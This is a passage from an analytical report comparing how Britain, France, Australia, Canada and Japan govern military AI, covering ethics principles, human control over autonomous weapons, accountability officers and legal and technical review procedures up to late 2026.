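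Outside reviewers have found gaps between the directive and daily work. JSP 936 requires staff to monitor a system's performance and to check it again after changes, because a model that tested well can fail six months into service. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that these duties are not yet written into contracts. In June 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas of difficulty, including deciding what evidence is adequate. They regard the directive as a foundation that still needs methods, guidance and organisational capability, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has tried to fill some of this gap with a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon recommends to suppliers as a guide to what the ministry expects.

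### France: a refusal with a narrow definition

France took its position on autonomous weapons before the Pentagon or NATO published AI principles. In April 2019 the armed forces minister, Florence Parly, declared that "Terminator will not parade on Bastille Day", meaning that France would not field such weapons. In January 2020 she asked the Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the minister, for an opinion. The committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021) endorsed her refusal and recommended that France not manufacture or export them either.

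The committee based its argument mainly on French institutions. It said a fully autonomous lethal weapon would break the chain of command and violate the constitutional principle that the country's leaders are free to direct its armed forces. Such a weapon would also offer no assurance of compliance with IHL, and would offend the honour and dignity of French soldiers. This fits Acharya's account of localisation well, because the committee attached an international concern to rules that French officers already valued.

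How much France gave up depends on the definition of "fully autonomous". The committee defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own rules of operation, including those for engaging targets, and can exceed its commander's limits. A weapon that identifies and attacks targets within a commander's limits of time and space is only "partially autonomous". France may use these weapons, subject to safeguards such as technical certification and a clear chain of responsibility.

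The radar-hunting drone described earlier is limited to two hours and a set stretch of coast. The Pentagon would call it an autonomous weapon and send it to senior review. The French committee would probably class it as partially autonomous, and so acceptable if it could not depart from its orders. However, the committee did not rule out "exceptional cases" in which commanders might accept a weapon that overrides its specifications.

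The committee itself said that the weapons France renounced did not exist in 2021. A July 2020 report of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, has a heading stating that a fully autonomous lethal weapon is of no operational interest to the armed forces. Few commanders would ask for a weapon that can change the orders they give it. The refusal therefore stopped nothing that would otherwise have gone ahead, but it could become a real limit if such weapons become more attractive.

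It also lacks a firm legal basis. The committee reports directly to the minister, as one of its members explained in War on the Rocks, but it only advises. When the opinion appeared, the ministry repeated its condemnation of fully autonomous weapons and said it would study the text before taking a position, ActuIA reported. Two members of parliament later proposed adding a sentence to the annex of the military spending law for 2024 to 2030, stating that new drones would always remain under human oversight, but they withdrew the amendment (Chatelain and Bayou, 2023, *Amendement n° DN549*).

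The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies by the French armed forces* (2025) covers decision-support systems, which the committee had left out of its 2021 opinion. It contains nine principles and twelve guidelines. One principle closely resembles NATO's principle on reliability, which calls for clearly defined uses and repeated testing. None of the 21 items mentions bias, although France had agreed to a NATO principle on it. The committee also wanted research to remain open "without stipulating any prohibitions", so that France would know what an enemy might use.

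The committee's most demanding advice was to conduct a full legal review whenever the forces develop AI or build it into a system, particularly for identifying targets or opening fire. France, which is bound by Article 36, already reviews legality at each stage of procurement, and again in service if a change could undermine the earlier finding. It has adopted less American vocabulary than Britain and relies more on a legal procedure that predates military AI.

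### When allies' rules differ

NATO presents its principles as a means to interoperability, the ability of members' forces to work together. The French and British cases give this explanation limited support. France had refused fully autonomous weapons two years before the alliance agreed on any principles, and Britain added a principle that no ally shared. If the need to fight together had been the deciding factor, both had good reason to stay closer to the American text. Interoperability does help explain the overlapping headings, and the British ministry describes its principles as "closely aligned with" NATO's. It can also be an argument for using more AI, as when the French committee counts easier coalition operations among the benefits of partially autonomous weapons.

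JSP 936 gives some idea of what would happen in a joint operation, though the ministry calls the details "a live discussion". Suppose an American headquarters sends a British commander a list of targets produced by its AI software. The directive treats an AI system's outputs as something allies may share, along with the system and its data. Before British forces use foreign AI or related data, the responsible senior officer or a delegate must be satisfied that it meets British policy and must have a statement of ethical assurance. Nobody could do that properly during a battle, so the British would have to examine the software beforehand, and they would depend on what the Americans chose to disclose about its data and tests. If what they learned was unsatisfactory, the commander could refuse the list or have British analysts verify each target.

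Britain is less strict about AI that it shares or exports. The officer "should" be satisfied "as far as possible" that the recipient will use it in line with British policy. The ministry therefore accepts some risk that an ally will use British software in ways that British forces are not allowed to.

Allies have managed larger differences than this. Britain and France have joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions and the United States has not, yet the treaty lets its members take part in operations alongside states that use the weapons. Common rules make joint operations easier, but allies can fight together without them. However, allies may find it harder to keep their AI systems separate than their cluster munitions, because a target list can pass through several countries' software before anyone acts on it, and the last officer in line may not know which rules applied at each step.

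### After January 2026

NATO kept its principles when the Pentagon issued its new AI strategy. The overview of emerging technologies on NATO's website, updated in 2026, still lists all six. In July 2026, the NATO Innovation Fund included them as an appendix to its strategy for responsible investment in technology companies (NIF, 2026).

Britain kept JSP 936. Hogan Lovells' 2026 commentary *AI in defence* still treats the directive as the main framework. It uses a fictional case to show how a supplier's limits on its AI can conflict with military need, much as Anthropic's did in Washington. The Ministry of Defence had promised to review the directive at least every two years, so the first review was due in November 2026. France had less to reconsider because its refusal of fully autonomous weapons and its legal reviews did not depend on the American principles.

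This continuity is weak evidence that the allies resisted Washington. NATO works by consensus, so an old text stays in place until every member agrees to change it. The alliance was also already in a hurry, saying in 2024 that it was "vital" to use new kinds of AI "as soon as possible".

The practical difficulty is traceability. The United States agreed to the principle in NATO in 2021, but the president's memorandum of June 2026 has no equivalent. A British officer who has to vouch for an American model may now find that its developers never kept the records this requires.

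## Australia and Canada: close allies that wrote their own methods

Australia and Canada set out to write their own military AI ethics principles and methods rather than copy the American text, though both belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with the United States, Britain and New Zealand. Australia began work in 2019, about half a year before the Pentagon adopted its five principles. By late 2026 it had an official policy, which used little of the method its own scientists had devised. Canada promised principles in 2024 but had not published them by late 2026.

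### A method instead of principles

In mid-2019, 104 people from 45 organisations spent three days in Canberra discussing how Australian forces could use AI ethically. The air force, the defence department's science agency and a research centre for autonomous systems ran the workshop. Officers, lawyers and academics attended, as did the International Committee of the Red Cross and arms makers such as BAE Systems and Thales.

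*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) describes how the organisers turned the discussion into a framework. Participants entered proposals on an online platform, where others voted on them and added evidence for or against. Only 56 people used it, and they made 84 proposals. The organisers kept those with strong evidence, more than eleven contributors and agreement from over 80 per cent of voters. After further consultation with defence officials, they settled on twenty topics.

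This procedure favoured ideas that few people opposed, because evidence against a proposal lowered its score. A subject with strong arguments on both sides could therefore be left off the list. One such subject, whether a machine may select a person to kill, is not among the twenty topics.

The organisers grouped the topics under five "facets", each with a question:

- Responsibility: who is responsible for AI? The topics are education and command.
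- Governance: how do people control it? The seven topics include human factors and the confidence a system reports in its own advice.
- Trust: how can people trust it? The seven topics include safety, testing and the supply chain.
- Law: how can forces use it lawfully? The topics are protected symbols and surrender, and de-escalation.
- Traceability: how do forces record what it does? The topics are explainability and accountability.

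Devitt and colleagues chose questions over principles because participants had found that existing principles could contradict one another and had no effect without a method. The framework still fits the American principles closely. A side-by-side table pairs "responsible", "governable" and "traceable" with one facet each, and puts both "equitable" and "reliable" under trust. The table lists "No equivalent" in the United States for law, which the Australian scientists made a separate heading several months before NATO did.

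Under the heading of law, NATO promised that its members' AI would comply with the law, while the Canberra participants asked whether AI could help forces comply. For example, a missile might recognise a red cross and turn away, even if the person who fired it had made a mistake. Devitt and colleagues add that an enemy could exploit such a weapon by painting red crosses on military equipment.

### How a project team would use the tools

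The report offers three tools. Suppose a company is building software that finds vehicles in drone video and suggests targets to an officer.

The team starts with a six-item checklist. The team describes the military setting and the decisions the software will support, in this case an officer's choice of whether to strike. It explains how the software and the officer will work together, and how the design guards against misuse. It also names its ethical framework, brings in specialists in fields such as law and human factors, and chooses its testing methods.

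Next the team fills in a risk matrix, with a row for each activity, such as testing whether the model mistakes ambulances for army trucks. Each row records the ethical issue, the level of risk, the planned actions, a timeline, the expected outcome, the person responsible and the progress so far. This makes it harder for people to assume that someone else is handling the issue.

The matrix's weakness is its risk column, where the team must estimate the risk "to the project objectives" of ignoring an issue, but not the risk to the people in the ambulance. In the report's worked example, a team removes unjust bias from an algorithm and records the outcome as less risk to the project, for instance through more "stakeholder buy-in". A team could complete the matrix properly and still treat civilian harm mainly as a risk to the project.

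Larger programmes whose ethical risk exceeds "a certain threshold", which the report does not define, also need a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan. The supplier writes this plan as part of its contract. It covers the same topics as the checklist in more detail, specifies when in the design process legal and ethical tests will take place, and explains how the supplier will supervise its subcontractors. Defence officials can use the plan to judge progress and prepare for the Article 36 weapons review.

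The plan could be the most useful of the three tools because it reaches suppliers early. Netta Goussac points out in an essay for SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, that the decisions militaries make during procurement often determine how they can use a system, including whether they can use it responsibly. An officer who receives the finished software can't easily add a record of how it chose its targets.

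None of the tools includes criteria for rejecting a project. The template for the supplier's plan refers to an "Australian Defence Framework for Ethical AI", which did not exist, and has "XXXX" in place of the document number.

### What became official in 2026

Australia's method was published as a research report, with a notice on the cover that it does not represent an official position. The Australian Department of Defence (2021) released the report that February and offered its findings to support the "potential development" of policy. iTnews' *Defence considers ethical checklist for AI* reported at the time that the checklist was under internal review and that projects could soon have to use it.

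Some people did use the method voluntarily. In the Defence Science and Technology Group's *Case Study*, defence scientists, the prime minister's department and the Australian National University applied it to a tactical command system, although the system was only "envisioned". *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) presents a case study on developing autonomous systems. In *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, Devitt and Copeland (2021) wrote that industry had adopted the framework, and gave the company Athena AI as their example. Devitt, the method's lead author, co-wrote the last two accounts, so they are not independent evidence that the method changed what companies built.

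For five years Australia had no official principles for military AI. The government's 2024 policy on responsible AI exempted the defence portfolio, according to InnovationAus' *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*. The Australian Department of Defence set official principles in March 2026 with its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026). The settings apply to the department, the defence force and the Australian Submarine Agency, and cover all AI from research to decommissioning. They require AI to be lawful, follow five principles and have controls proportionate to its risks.

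The five principles are accountable, bias and harm mitigation, explainable, human-centric, and reliable and secure. The department says it drew on Australian civilian policy, but much of the wording resembles that of its allies. "Bias and harm mitigation" is also a heading in British policy, and "well-defined use cases" appears in NATO's principles. The requirement that personnel exercise "informed judgement and care" is close to the Pentagon's wording. The official policy is therefore closer to the allies' wording than the Australian scientists' 2021 method was, and the department does not list that method among its related documents.

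The American principle "Governable" required an off switch, but none of Australia's five principles does. Instead, an official chooses a "control model" for each system. The department's examples range from direct human oversight to machines teaming with machines.

The Australian policy's main addition is the Accountable Officer, an official whom every AI capability must have. When a capability passes from acquisition into service, for instance, the outgoing officer must document its risks and limits and hand over responsibility in writing. After a mistaken strike, investigators could use these records to establish who had accepted which risk. But the officer is typically someone like a capability manager, whose job is to get the system into service. The policy also has no equivalent of Britain's requirement to refer the gravest risks to a senior civil servant or a minister. Australia's Defence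 AI Centre is to develop ways of checking compliance, but it is also responsible for speeding up the use of AI.

The strongest check is the older Article 36 review, which could rule a weapon out. Personnel must seek legal advice as early as possible on any weapon that contains AI, to find out whether and when it needs this review.

The department also says the settings implement Australia's commitments under the Political Declaration and the REAIM summits. It published them two months after the Pentagon issued a strategy that does not mention the Declaration. The settings carry a 2025 copyright notice, so officials may have drafted them before Washington changed course, but officials did not withdraw them afterwards.

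### Control spread over nine stages

Australia has argued in Geneva that human control need not come at the moment of attack. In a 2019 working paper for the CCW expert group, it described a nine-stage "system of control". The system starts with law and policy, followed by design, testing and review, and the training and certification of users. Before an operation, the force selects a weapon, sets limits on its use, and trains and certifies those who will deploy it. Rules on the use of force apply during the operation, and an evaluation follows.

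This fairly describes how armed forces already control weapons. Nobody steers an artillery shell after firing it, and its lawful use depends on earlier work by engineers, lawyers and trainers. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) treats the system as an attempt to supply what most AI principles lack, a structure that connects general values to measurable standards. Devitt and colleagues quote General Angus Campbell, then chief of the defence force, who thought human discretion was important at some point but said "that point of interface will vary".

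The objection is that control spread over nine stages may leave no identifiable moment when a person decides to attack. In the case of the radar-hunting drone, lawyers approved it, engineers tested it and a commander set the limits for its two-hour search of the coast. An hour after launch, a bus stops beside a radar. The tests, done years earlier, could not account for the bus, and the commander does not know it is there. Proportionality depends on somebody weighing the harm to civilians, and nobody has done that for the passengers.

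Australia could answer that the commander made the decision by launching the drone within those limits after judging the risk to civilians along the coast. That answer works for a short mission over empty ground. It becomes less convincing as the area and duration grow, and the list of nine stages sets no maximum for either. The Australian campaign group SafeGround wants a treaty to settle the matter. Its *Australia's Position on Autonomous Weapons Inadequate; Time for Clearer Policy* calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that cannot be used with meaningful human control, and on those that target people.

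The Australian researchers Devitt and colleagues asked who is in command of an AI system: the programmer, the buyer, the person who deployed it or the person who relied on it. They warned of "moral crumple zones", in which the nearest operator takes the blame for a failure of the whole system. The Accountable Officer partly solves this, because a named person is now always on record as responsible. But that officer is responsible for a capability at one stage of its life, which is different from deciding whether to carry out a particular attack.

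The government also used the system of control to argue against new law. Devitt and Copeland quote its position that states which uphold their existing obligations do not need a specific ban on autonomous weapons "at this time". In 2015, however, a Senate committee had said it was not convinced that existing law should be the only control on these weapons, and recommended that Australia support international efforts to regulate them.

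### Canada's promised principles

Canada's defence department funded early advice on military AI ethics in the form of a study written for Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research organisation. *Charting the way forward* (Marijan, 2021) compares the positions of Germany, Spain, the European Union and thirteen countries in the AI Partnership for Defense, which the United States launched in 2020.

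Marijan compared approaches that Canada could choose from, but she did not draft principles for it. Canada could follow the Pentagon's principles, which she expected to inform much of the discussion among allies. It could move towards the EU's approach, which relied more on regulation and rights. It could also press for a wider process that included China and Russia. Marijan doubted that enough states would accept norms they had no part in writing.

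She found that defence documents shared some principles, chiefly reliability, accountability and respect for rights. She found other possible principles in civilian documents on AI ethics, including privacy and "non-maleficence", or doing no more harm than necessary. She wrote that applying non-maleficence to autonomous weapons could involve a ban on targeting people, which would have gone well beyond the American text. She also warned that Canada might be pressured to conform to its partners' positions in the CCW talks, where Canada and Australia later co-sponsored draft articles with the United States.

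Canada's Department of National Defence launched its first AI strategy in March 2024. In *Line of Effort 3*, the strategy's chapter on ethics, the department promised that a new AI centre would develop ethics principles, a risk framework and operating practices. The chapter gives no deadline. It mentions NATO's principles as a standard to build on, but ties the risk framework to Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which officials wrote for administrative decisions. Acharya would call this grafting a foreign idea on to a local rule. The framework may not suit weapons, because it was to consider risks to the rights, health and economic interests of the people a system affects. Those criteria are sensible for administrative decisions such as pension claims but offer little help in deciding when to attack an enemy soldier.

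The centre opened in the summer of 2024, but in late 2025 Goussac wrote only that Canada had "committed in 2024" to develop principles for military AI. She listed France, the United States, Britain and Japan among the governments that had already set out theirs. In June 2026 the Department of National Defence's *Enabling the Defence Team for an AI-driven future* (2026) described a centre that provides "responsible AI frameworks" and is developing playbooks, guidance and an inventory of AI projects. The article does not mention a set of ethics principles, and it directs staff to an internal website for more information. As of early December, Canada does not appear to have made any such principles public.

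The strategy from Canada's Department of National Defence has a section called *Guiding Principles*, which a reader could mistake for the missing text. The section covers how to adopt AI, with advice on agile project management and on investing where AI can be a "combat multiplier".

In 2021 Canada agreed to NATO's six principles, which are the closest thing it has to a public ethics code for military AI. It also endorsed the REAIM document in Seoul in 2024, where its defence minister, Bill Blair, said that AI would improve the work of military personnel but not replace it, CKOM reported.

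### Care or low priority?

| Question | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a text? | Yes, since March 2026 | NATO's principles only; no published national set |
| Is there a responsible office? | Defence AI Centre, plus an Accountable Officer for each capability | AI centre, since 2024 |
| Is there a review that can say no? | Article 36 review for weapons; no ethics veto in the published policy | Article 36 review for weapons; promised risk framework not public |
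| Is there a known case? | None disclosed | None disclosed |
| Does it support binding rules abroad? | Has called a ban premature | Has hedged on a ban |

Canada has a reasonable defence of its delay. Its strategy says that many organisations have written AI ethics principles but most have not explained how to put them into practice. A department that believed this might well build its playbooks and project inventory before writing its principles. It could even end up with better rules than a ministry that published five one-word principles in its first year. But the tools are on an internal website, so outsiders can't tell whether they contain limits or only advice on getting projects approved.

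Other evidence suggests that the department did not see the principles as urgent, since it was able to set dates and publish documents for adopting AI. It wants its forces to be "AI-enabled" by 2030, and in February 2026 it released an industrial strategy that treats AI as critical, according to Signal49 Research's *AI on the Horizon* (2026). NATO membership probably made it easier to delay the principles, because ministers could point to the alliance's text.

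Although Australia had no such text to fall back on, it took five years to move from the research report to an official policy. The policy is a short statement of general requirements without the method's checklist, risk matrix or supplier's plan, which suggests that officials did not spend those years refining the method. Internal procedures may still include these tools, but the published policy does not direct project teams to them.

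Drafting principles slowly is careful only if the forces hold back systems until the principles are ready, and neither Australia nor Canada is known to have done so. In February 2021, eleven days after Australia released the method, its uncrewed Loyal Wingman aircraft completed a test flight on a pre-programmed route, and the air force announced an order for six. Air Vice-Marshal Cath Roberts, the air force's head of capability, said that ethical and legal issues had to be "resolved at the same pace that the technology is developed".

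## Japan: imported principles turned into a review of weapons research

In July 2024, four months after Canada's defence department promised AI ethics principles, Japan's Ministry of Defense promised guidelines for its weapons researchers, which it published in June 2025. Under the guidelines, the ministry will cancel a project if it fails a legal and policy review. Neither Australia nor Canada has published such a rule.

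The promise formed part of the ministry's first general policy on AI, so the rules on responsible research came out of a plan to use more AI. In that policy, the Ministry of Defense (2024) said that the United States was considering AI for its command systems and that China was reportedly using it to strengthen its drones. It added that the Self-Defense Forces had to use their people more efficiently because Japan's population was shrinking and ageing. Hinata-Yamaguchi quotes a passage in which the ministry feared becoming an "inefficient, outdated organization" if it did not use AI well (Hinata-Yamaguchi, 2026, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Defence Planning*).

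### Foreign models and Japanese rules

The Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development of AI-Equipped Defense Systems* begins with a survey of other countries' policies. From the United States it cites the five principles of 2020, a 2022 plan to implement them, and the Political Declaration. It also cites Britain's 2022 policy and the French ethics committee's 2021 opinion, and reports that both governments oppose research on fully autonomous lethal weapons. The ministry does not mention how narrowly the French committee defined such weapons, so a Japanese engineer who relied on the survey would think that France had ruled out more than it has. The other international sources are a REAIM outcome document and two texts from the CCW expert group, its 2019 guiding principles and a 2023 report.

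The main Japanese sources are the 2024 policy and Japan's 2024 working paper for the UN. The ministry also requires projects to comply with Japanese law. Hinata-Yamaguchi says they must also meet economy ministry standards, which the guideline does not name.

The ministry's Requirement A covers law and policy, and rests on positions that Japan had already taken at the UN. Requirement B is a set of technical conditions that largely follow foreign ethics principles. Its stated purpose is to check that a prototype that satisfied Requirement A as a concept will still do so when deployed. The ministry therefore uses the borrowed principles as engineering tests of whether a weapon stays within a limit that Japan had set for itself, much as Acharya's account of localisation would predict.

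### From concept to prototype

The review mainly covers projects to build prototypes that use machine learning. One example in the Ministry of Defense's *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025) is a system of uncrewed ground vehicles planned for development from 2025 to 2027. The vehicles could keep watch, carry supplies or patients, and destroy enemy uncrewed vehicles.

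Officials first decide whether the AI's output affects any function that can destroy something. If the AI only helps a vehicle deliver supplies, they class it as low-risk, and the project office checks its own work against the technical requirements at ordinary progress meetings. If the AI helps the vehicle find and destroy an enemy, the project needs a legal and policy review before it can start.

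The reviewers apply two tests:

- A-1: Forces must be able to use the weapon lawfully. The reviewers ask whether the concept avoids unnecessary suffering, distinguishes military targets from civilians, and includes measures to prevent disproportionate attacks. It must also leave room for precautions at every point from the choice of a target to the attack.
- A-2: The weapon must not be a lethal autonomous weapon that operates completely without human involvement. The reviewers ask whether the concept lets people exercise an appropriate level of judgment and keeps the weapon within a responsible chain of command.

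A meeting that makes the ministry's overall decisions on AI equipment reviews the project and questions the project office. Its members include legal experts and the offices responsible for the subject, and the ministry's slides show them all as government personnel. If they find the project ineligible, the ministry cancels it at that point.

A project that passes becomes "high-risk" and goes on to a technical review. Ministry staff who know about AI meet separately to question the project office before work begins, and again before design approval, testing and operation. They may consult outside experts. The text does not make cancellation automatic if a project fails the technical review, and it leaves the detailed procedures to separate rules. Presumably the project office would fix the fault and try again.

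This review covers some weapons that the Pentagon's senior review does not. For example, a missile whose AI recognises a target that an operator has already chosen counts as semi-autonomous in the United States and needs no senior review. In Japan, the same missile needs both reviews because its AI affects a destructive function. However, the American directive names the senior officials who must agree, while the Japanese guideline does not specify anyone's rank.

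Test A-2 excludes less than it may appear to. The Japanese original, *装備品等の研究開発における責任あるＡＩ適用ガイドライン*, describes the forbidden weapon as one that human involvement "does not reach". The commander of the radar-hunting drone described earlier sets its limits and launches it, and the reviewers could approve the drone if they thought that was enough human involvement. The guideline does not define "appropriate", so they have roughly as much discretion as American reviewers.

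The ministry can also change A-2 more easily than A-1. It describes A-2 as Japan's current policy and says it will consider revising the test if international discussions lead it to new ideas. A revision could make the test stricter or looser.

### The seven technical requirements

Requirement B has seven parts. The pairings with the American principles of 2020 are approximate.

| Requirement | What the reviewers check | Closest American principle |
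|---|---|---|
| B-1: Human responsibility | Operators can intervene and keep appropriate control, and their duties are clear | Responsible |
| B-2: Operator understanding | Operators can learn how the system behaves, avoid relying on it too much, and correct faults | Traceable |
| B-3: Fairness | The project sets fairness requirements for its data and keeps bias within an acceptable level | Equitable |
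| B-4: Verifiability and transparency | Records of methods, data and algorithms allow later checks, and a specified person is accountable | Traceable |
| B-5: Reliability and validity | Tests use several measures and realistic data, and the design allows for security and maintenance | Reliable |
| B-6: Safety | A safety mechanism reduces the risk of malfunction or serious failure | Governable |
| B-7: Legal compliance | The project has considered how to prevent breaches of law and internal rules during use | No separate principle |

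B-4 would be the most useful requirement to an investigator after a mistaken strike. It calls for records of the design, the algorithms and the training data, whereas the British directive allows heavy reliance on test performance. B-6 is weaker than its American counterpart because it does not explicitly require an off switch. However, the ministry reprints that measure from the Political Declaration elsewhere in the guideline, and B-1 requires operator control.

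The requirements contain no numbers, so the reviewers must decide what level of bias is "acceptable" and how many measures make a test sufficiently varied. Some of this discretion is unavoidable, since a mine detector and a missile should not have to meet the same error rate. But the ministry has not published any thresholds it applied to a real project, so outsiders can't tell whether its reviewers are strict.

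American influence is strongest in this technical part. The ministry based two of its questions under B-5 on Pentagon testing guides. The Pentagon toolkit in its appendix includes a nine-question survey that measures how much people trust a system. Another tool, FairML, shows whether a model's predictions depend on attributes such as gender and race. It would be more useful to a team building software to screen job applicants than to a weapons team that needs to know how often its model mistakes an ambulance for an army truck.

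### What the review leaves out

The guideline covers equipment from the concept stage to the end of research and development, but does not set up a review for purchases. This is a large gap, because Japan is buying drones as well as developing them. The Japan Ministry of Defense's *Direction of Defense Capability Transformation (2)* (2026) lists research, demonstrations and acquisition of uncrewed systems for intelligence, targeting, attack and combat support. The 2026 budget includes ¥100.1 billion for uncrewed systems. An attack drone bought ready-made would not need to pass A-2 or the seven technical requirements under this guideline. Japan must still carry out an Article 36 review because it has joined Additional Protocol I, but that review covers only legality.

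The guideline encourages developers to involve the units that will operate a system and to let them try out prototypes. Once testing has reduced the risks to an acceptable level, those units become responsible for managing them. The guideline does not regulate use in combat, such as how much time an operator should have to check a target or when a commander should switch a system off.

The Ministry of Defense promised to consider case by case how far the guideline should apply to projects that had already begun by June 2025. Three of the four example projects in its slides had started in earlier financial years, so at most one could have gone through the new review from the start. The three were an underwater vehicle, a combat-support boat and AI for uncrewed aircraft, and the underwater project was due to finish before the guideline existed.

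The guideline also does not cover a weapon that selects its targets by rules a programmer wrote by hand, because its definition of AI includes only machine learning. Japan's general policy against fully autonomous lethal weapons would still apply to such a weapon, but the project would not have to go through the guideline's procedure.

Decision-support software is harder to classify because the risk level depends on whether the AI's output affects a destructive function within the same system. A program that ranks targets on a screen at headquarters does not fire anything, so officials could reasonably class it as low-risk and let the project office do its own assessment. They could also reason that the program's list determines what a missile hits, and send the program to review. The text supports either reading, and the choice matters greatly because target selection is the American use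 of AI that the ministry most admires.

Even where the review applies, ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects, using whatever data companies choose to disclose. Missing data would be a particular problem for B-4, because the records it requires may include what a company considers its most valuable intellectual property. The guideline gives the ministry no power to compel disclosure, though the ministry could make it a condition of its contracts.

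The ministry also has a reason not to demand too much from developers. According to Hinata-Yamaguchi, it meant the guideline partly to attract companies and universities, many of which have long hesitated to work with the military. Some object because of the pacifist constitution, while others expect burdensome regulation. Clear rules may reassure both groups, but demanding all their training data might drive away those worried about regulation. He adds that Japan wanted to convince its allies that it would manage AI securely, after Chinese hacking of its defence network.

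### A fighter drone that may lose contact

No public record shows that the review has led the ministry to refuse, delay or change a project. That may be weak evidence of how strict the review is, because it was only eighteen months old by December 2026 and there may have been few projects to refuse. In March 2026, Hinata-Yamaguchi judged that Japan's actual progress with military AI had been "modest and incremental".

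The best evidence of the guideline in use is the Ministry of Defense's August 2026 call for proposals, *ＡＩ技術の適用方法の具体化に関する研究に係る説明書*. The ministry wanted research on AI for drones that will fly alongside Japan's next fighter aircraft. It set a reference price of about ¥602 million and asked for results by March 2029, for use in the later design of the drones.

The call cites the guideline and treats its rule on human judgment as a precondition. It also explains why the rule will be hard to follow. Bad weather or enemy jamming may cut the link between the drone and the people directing it. A human decision may take an unpredictable length of time or never reach the drone. The ministry therefore wanted drones that can understand their surroundings, decide and act when instructions stop, and explain their reasons to a pilot in ordinary language.

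Some of the guideline's technical requirements have clearly reached the engineers. In wording close to that of B-5 and B-6, the call asks for tests based on varied measures and for safety mechanisms that reduce the risk of malfunction or serious failure. It also warns that machine learning may behave unpredictably in situations outside its training data, and that existing methods cannot adequately prove such software airworthy.

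The selection criteria give more weight to autonomy. One compulsory criterion is whether the bidder can develop software that assesses a situation and chooses actions autonomously in combat among several aircraft, including with medium-range missiles. No criterion specifically scores how the bidder would preserve human judgment, although proposals must address everything in the description.

The call does not settle who authorises a missile launch after the link fails. A pilot might approve a particular target before losing contact, in which case the drone would be carrying out a human decision. A broader approval to attack any hostile aircraft in an area would leave the choice of target to the drone. Designers could also make the drone hold fire until the link returns, at the risk of losing it to an enemy drone with no such limit. If reviewers insisted on holding fire, the guideline would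 have produced restraint at the expense of some combat performance, even though the air force had a strong reason to want the opposite.

### Keeping pace with American targeting

The pressure to automate comes partly from Japan's alliance with the United States. On 4 September 2026 the ministry presented its analysis of the war with Iran to a panel on strengthening Japan's defences. According to Adnkronos, the ministry concluded that American forces had used AI to select both targets and means of attack. Iran had responded by using large numbers of drones and closing the Strait of Hormuz. The ministry inferred that a new way of fighting had become established and that the Self-Defense Forces must keep up with the speed of American decisions.

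The reported findings cover speed and efficiency but not targeting errors, such as the American strike on a girls' school. An ally that tries to match American speed has less time for the checks that might catch such an error.

The warning that a slower Japan would find it hard to work with American forces is plausible. If an American headquarters expects a target to move within minutes, a Japanese officer who takes an hour to verify it cannot contribute much to that attack. But the allies could assign Japanese forces tasks that allow more time, or agree in advance which targets need a second check.

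Other parts of the ministry had been pushing in the same direction. In April, its Defense Science and Technology Board (2026) called for more AI in command support and uncrewed systems, citing the American shift towards missions that assume the use of AI. The board stated that its report was not official policy. In June, the Ministry of Defense's *Transformation of Defense Capabilities* (2026) called a fall in military personnel unavoidable in the medium to long term. The budget request for the 2027 financial year, *令和９年度概算要求の概要* (2026), then put AI first among nine priorities.

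These pressures have not yet led Japanese forces to adopt AI quickly. Hinata-Yamaguchi describes small AI units, a shortage of specialists and a cautious bureaucracy that resists changes to its procedures. He expects Japan to need time even to connect to the more complex American command systems. For now, these obstacles may slow military AI in Japan more than the ethics review does, and the ministry is trying to remove the obstacles.

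### A new policy above an unchanged guideline

The ministry calls its 2025 guideline a "living document", but no second version appears to be public. On 27 November 2026 the ministry replaced the higher-level 2024 policy with a revised one, the Defense AI Vision, which applies to the ministry's use of AI in general.

The new policy has five principles. Humans keep judgment and responsibility; use must follow law and rules; and AI must be safe, reliable, transparent and accountable. The ministry must also be able to keep using the technology and data it needs on its own terms, and must introduce and improve AI quickly, starting from each mission's needs. Bias is not in any of the five headings, but the research guideline has a separate requirement for it.

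The 2024 policy said that "human involvement must be ensured", while the new one says that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility". The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026) describes this as stronger language on oversight. The new wording is clearer about who is responsible for a mistake, but it may not lead to a person doing more before an attack, because a commander can be fully responsible for a system that acts without human approval.

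The ministry also wants to move beyond having people merely confirm what AI produces, according to *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」* (2026) from the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. People would set the AI's purpose and authority, supervise it according to the risk, and step in when necessary. This could improve on having an officer approve every item on a list without thinking, but it could also mean that nobody approves individual items any more. The result will depend on how much authority commanders give the software and whether supervisors have time to intervene.

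The practical safeguards require users and supervisors to receive training against automation bias. They also require staff to monitor AI after its introduction, reassess it regularly and return to an earlier version if necessary. In command systems, officers should be able to see, as far as possible, the assumptions, information and limits behind a suggestion. The software will still sort information and narrow the options, so officers may never see an option it left out.

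Japan repeats in the new policy that it has no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the overall direction is towards wider use of AI. In *防衛省はなぜAI活用を急ぐのか* (2026), the journalist Hiroaki Kojima finds the 2024 policy somewhat restrained and the new one more active. He notes that the defence ministry wants its AI to work more closely with American systems but also wants to avoid depending on particular suppliers. He considers it difficult to avoid that dependence when American companies dominate the market.

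The new policy requires AI to comply with international and Japanese law from research through operation, so its principles apply more widely than the 2025 guideline. It does not extend the guideline's review to purchased weapons. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that the ministry's digital chief will also take charge of AI and data, and that a later plan will set out the priority projects, with their budgets and deadlines. The ministry has yet to specify which missions require a human supervisor to be present, or when that person must be able to intervene.

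## India and Singapore: principles centred on reliability and risk

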